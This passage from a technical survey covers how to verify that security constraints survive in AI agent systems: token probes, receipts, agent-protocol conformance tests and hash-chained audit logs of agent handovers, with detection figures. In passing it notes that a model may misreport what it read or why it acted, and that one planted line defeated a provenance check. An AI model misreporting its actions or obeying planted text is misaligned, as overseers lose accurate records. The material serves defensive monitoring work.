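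The 2025 advisory on Authlib, published by OSV, describes a test with signed tokens, one of which had an invented critical field called `bork`. The Nimbus library for Java and the jose library for Node.js rejected that token, while Authlib 1.6.3 verified its signature and returned its contents. Because the field has no meaning, a developer can run this test without building a real security extension.

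A certificate authority (CA) can sign a "precertificate" and submit it to a public log as evidence that it may issue the matching web certificate, according to *Precertificate Profile*, a clause in the CA/Browser Forum's rules. The precertificate is structured like an ordinary certificate but has a critical "poison" extension, which the CA adds so that software that follows the standard will refuse it. A tester could install a precertificate on a test server and see which programs connect anyway. A program might pass only because it recognises the poison extension, so critical extensions with invented identifiers make a stricter test.

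Probes have to stay separate from real work. An identity provider that added an invented critical field to its users' tokens would lock them out of every service that correctly rejected unknown critical fields. Frequent refusals may also fill error logs or lead a receiver to block the sender.

### Receipts

A receipt is a receiver's statement of which constraints it applied to a message. It can cover all real traffic, whereas probes and markers cover only a sample. Suppose a hospital sends scans to a research program with two rules attached, and the program returns this invented receipt:

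```
{ "message": "scan-batch-17",
  "applied": ["no-export"],
  "not_understood": ["delete-after-30-days"] }
```

The hospital's software compares the receipt with the rules it sent. Here, the deletion rule arrived but the program does not support it. If a rule is in neither list, an intermediary or parser probably discarded it. A2A's list of activated extensions is a simple receipt, although agents do not have to send it.

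A missing entry in a receipt should trigger a response, such as an alarm or a halt before the next batch, so that somebody acts on it. Thomson and Pauly argue similarly that automated error reports matter most where software also recovers from errors automatically, because no person notices the failure.

A receipt alone does not prove that the receiver applied a rule. The receiver's code may list a rule once it has parsed the rule, even if the enforcement code is missing. Kubernetes similarly accepts a network policy even if nothing in the cluster enforces it. A dishonest operator can also have the software list rules it does not enforce, and a signature on the receipt would not reveal this. The evidence is stronger if the component that blocks the action writes the receipt and occasional marker tests confirm it. If the receipt lists the email rule as applied but the test email still arrives,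 the company should stop relying on the receipts.

Shah and Kathrotia require the host's code to write every record because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Text in the agent's context is also easy to forge. In a study they cite, one planted line caused a simple check on the origin of data to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Matching each tool result to a call that the host had issued prevented this.

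### Conformance tests for agent protocols

A conformance test checks whether software follows its specification. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, March 2026), a forerunner of the formal analysis of five agent protocols, describes how to derive such tests from the specification's text.

1. People extract the clauses that affect behaviour and label each as a "must", a "should", a "may" or not specified. For MCP, this produced 37 clauses from eight documents.
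2. They convert the clauses into a model that keeps the protocol's own steps separate from accidents and attacks.
3. As in the later analysis, a program searches the model for violations of security properties, and the researchers replay some of them on real software.
4. They classify each result as a fault in the specification, the software or both, as an error in their model, or as an ambiguity in the text.

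The search found 33 violations in the five specifications. In five further models of connected protocols or servers, 20 of 21 properties failed. In one of these failures, a constraint is silently dropped when an operation that needs the user's consent under one protocol goes through another that has no consent rule.

Zheng and Zhang then ran 42 tests on reference software and confirmed some violations. They do not report how many of the tests failed, and they withheld some findings until developers could respond. In one example they give, the reference software did not sanitise tool outputs, although MCP required servers to do so.

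The labels from the first step limit what a conformance test can find. MCP recommends that hosts ask for consent but does not require it, so a host that deletes a database without asking can pass every test of the mandatory clauses. An end-to-end marker test would still catch the missing consent request.

The exact form of a property matters too. Zheng and Zhang want every operation to produce an audit record, but their formula requires only that there be at least as many records as messages. A program could log one message twice, fail to log another, and still satisfy the formula.

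The models contained only two or three agents, so finding no violation does not show that a larger system is safe. The searches also allowed attacks such as planted instructions, so the 33 violations are not a count of the rules that software loses when no one is attacking it.

### Auditing the handovers in a long agent run

When a long run goes wrong, the log often doesn't show where a rule disappeared, because most logs record model calls and tool calls but not how the host moved or rewrote information between them. Shah and Kathrotia's November 2026 design also records eight kinds of transfer.

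| Transfer | Example of a check |
|---|---|
| A tool result enters the context. | Does it match a call that the host issued? |
| The host loads rule files, tool definitions and memories. | Which control enforces each rule? |
| The host compacts the history. | Is each of the user's constraints still there? |
| The agent saves a memory. | Where did the claim come from? |
| The host merges memories. | Does the result keep the limits of its sources? |
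| The agent delegates a task. | Does the sub-agent have only permissions that the first agent had? |
| The agent acts. | Which approval covers the action, and has the agent already used it? |
| The host undoes earlier steps. | Did it restore the files, the history and the model server's stored state together? |

Each record contains a hash of the previous one, which exposes later edits, and the host keeps the records where the agent cannot change them. The check on rule files could be especially revealing, because Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which 84–96% of the security rules in agents' instruction files had no matching control in the host.

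The design was implemented in software and tested on 240 multi-step scenarios. Half were normal, and the other half each contained a planted fault from one of six groups, including constraints dropped during compaction, memories that lost their source's limits, and approvals reused after the host had undone a step.

| What the software recorded | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faulty runs with the right step identified |
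|---|---|---|---|
| Standard activity traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| All transfers, with fixed checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| All transfers, with fixed and model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The fixed checks compare items such as hashes, labels and identifiers. They missed only the cases in which a summary reworded the text and lost a constraint but kept every identifier. Detecting those cases takes a model. When Shah and Kathrotia removed the links between each piece of text and its sources, they could identify the step at fault in 48.3% of faulty runs, down from 98.3%.

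The detection rates are probably optimistic, since the same researchers chose the faults and designed the records meant to reveal them. There were no false alarms in 120 normal runs, but by the 3/n rule, the true rate could be as high as 2.5%. At that rate, a service with 10,000 normal runs a day would have 250 false alarms daily. Shah and Kathrotia have not tested the design on live systems, and nobody has measured how well the model-based check finds lost constraints in real failures.

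The fixed checks are lightweight enough to run all the time. They typically took 12 to 22 microseconds per transfer, or 82 for compaction, and a record averaged 524 bytes. The model-based check requires an extra model call, but a host could limit it to compactions. If the check finds that a summary has lost a constraint, the host can block the summary or restore the missing text before the agent takes another step.
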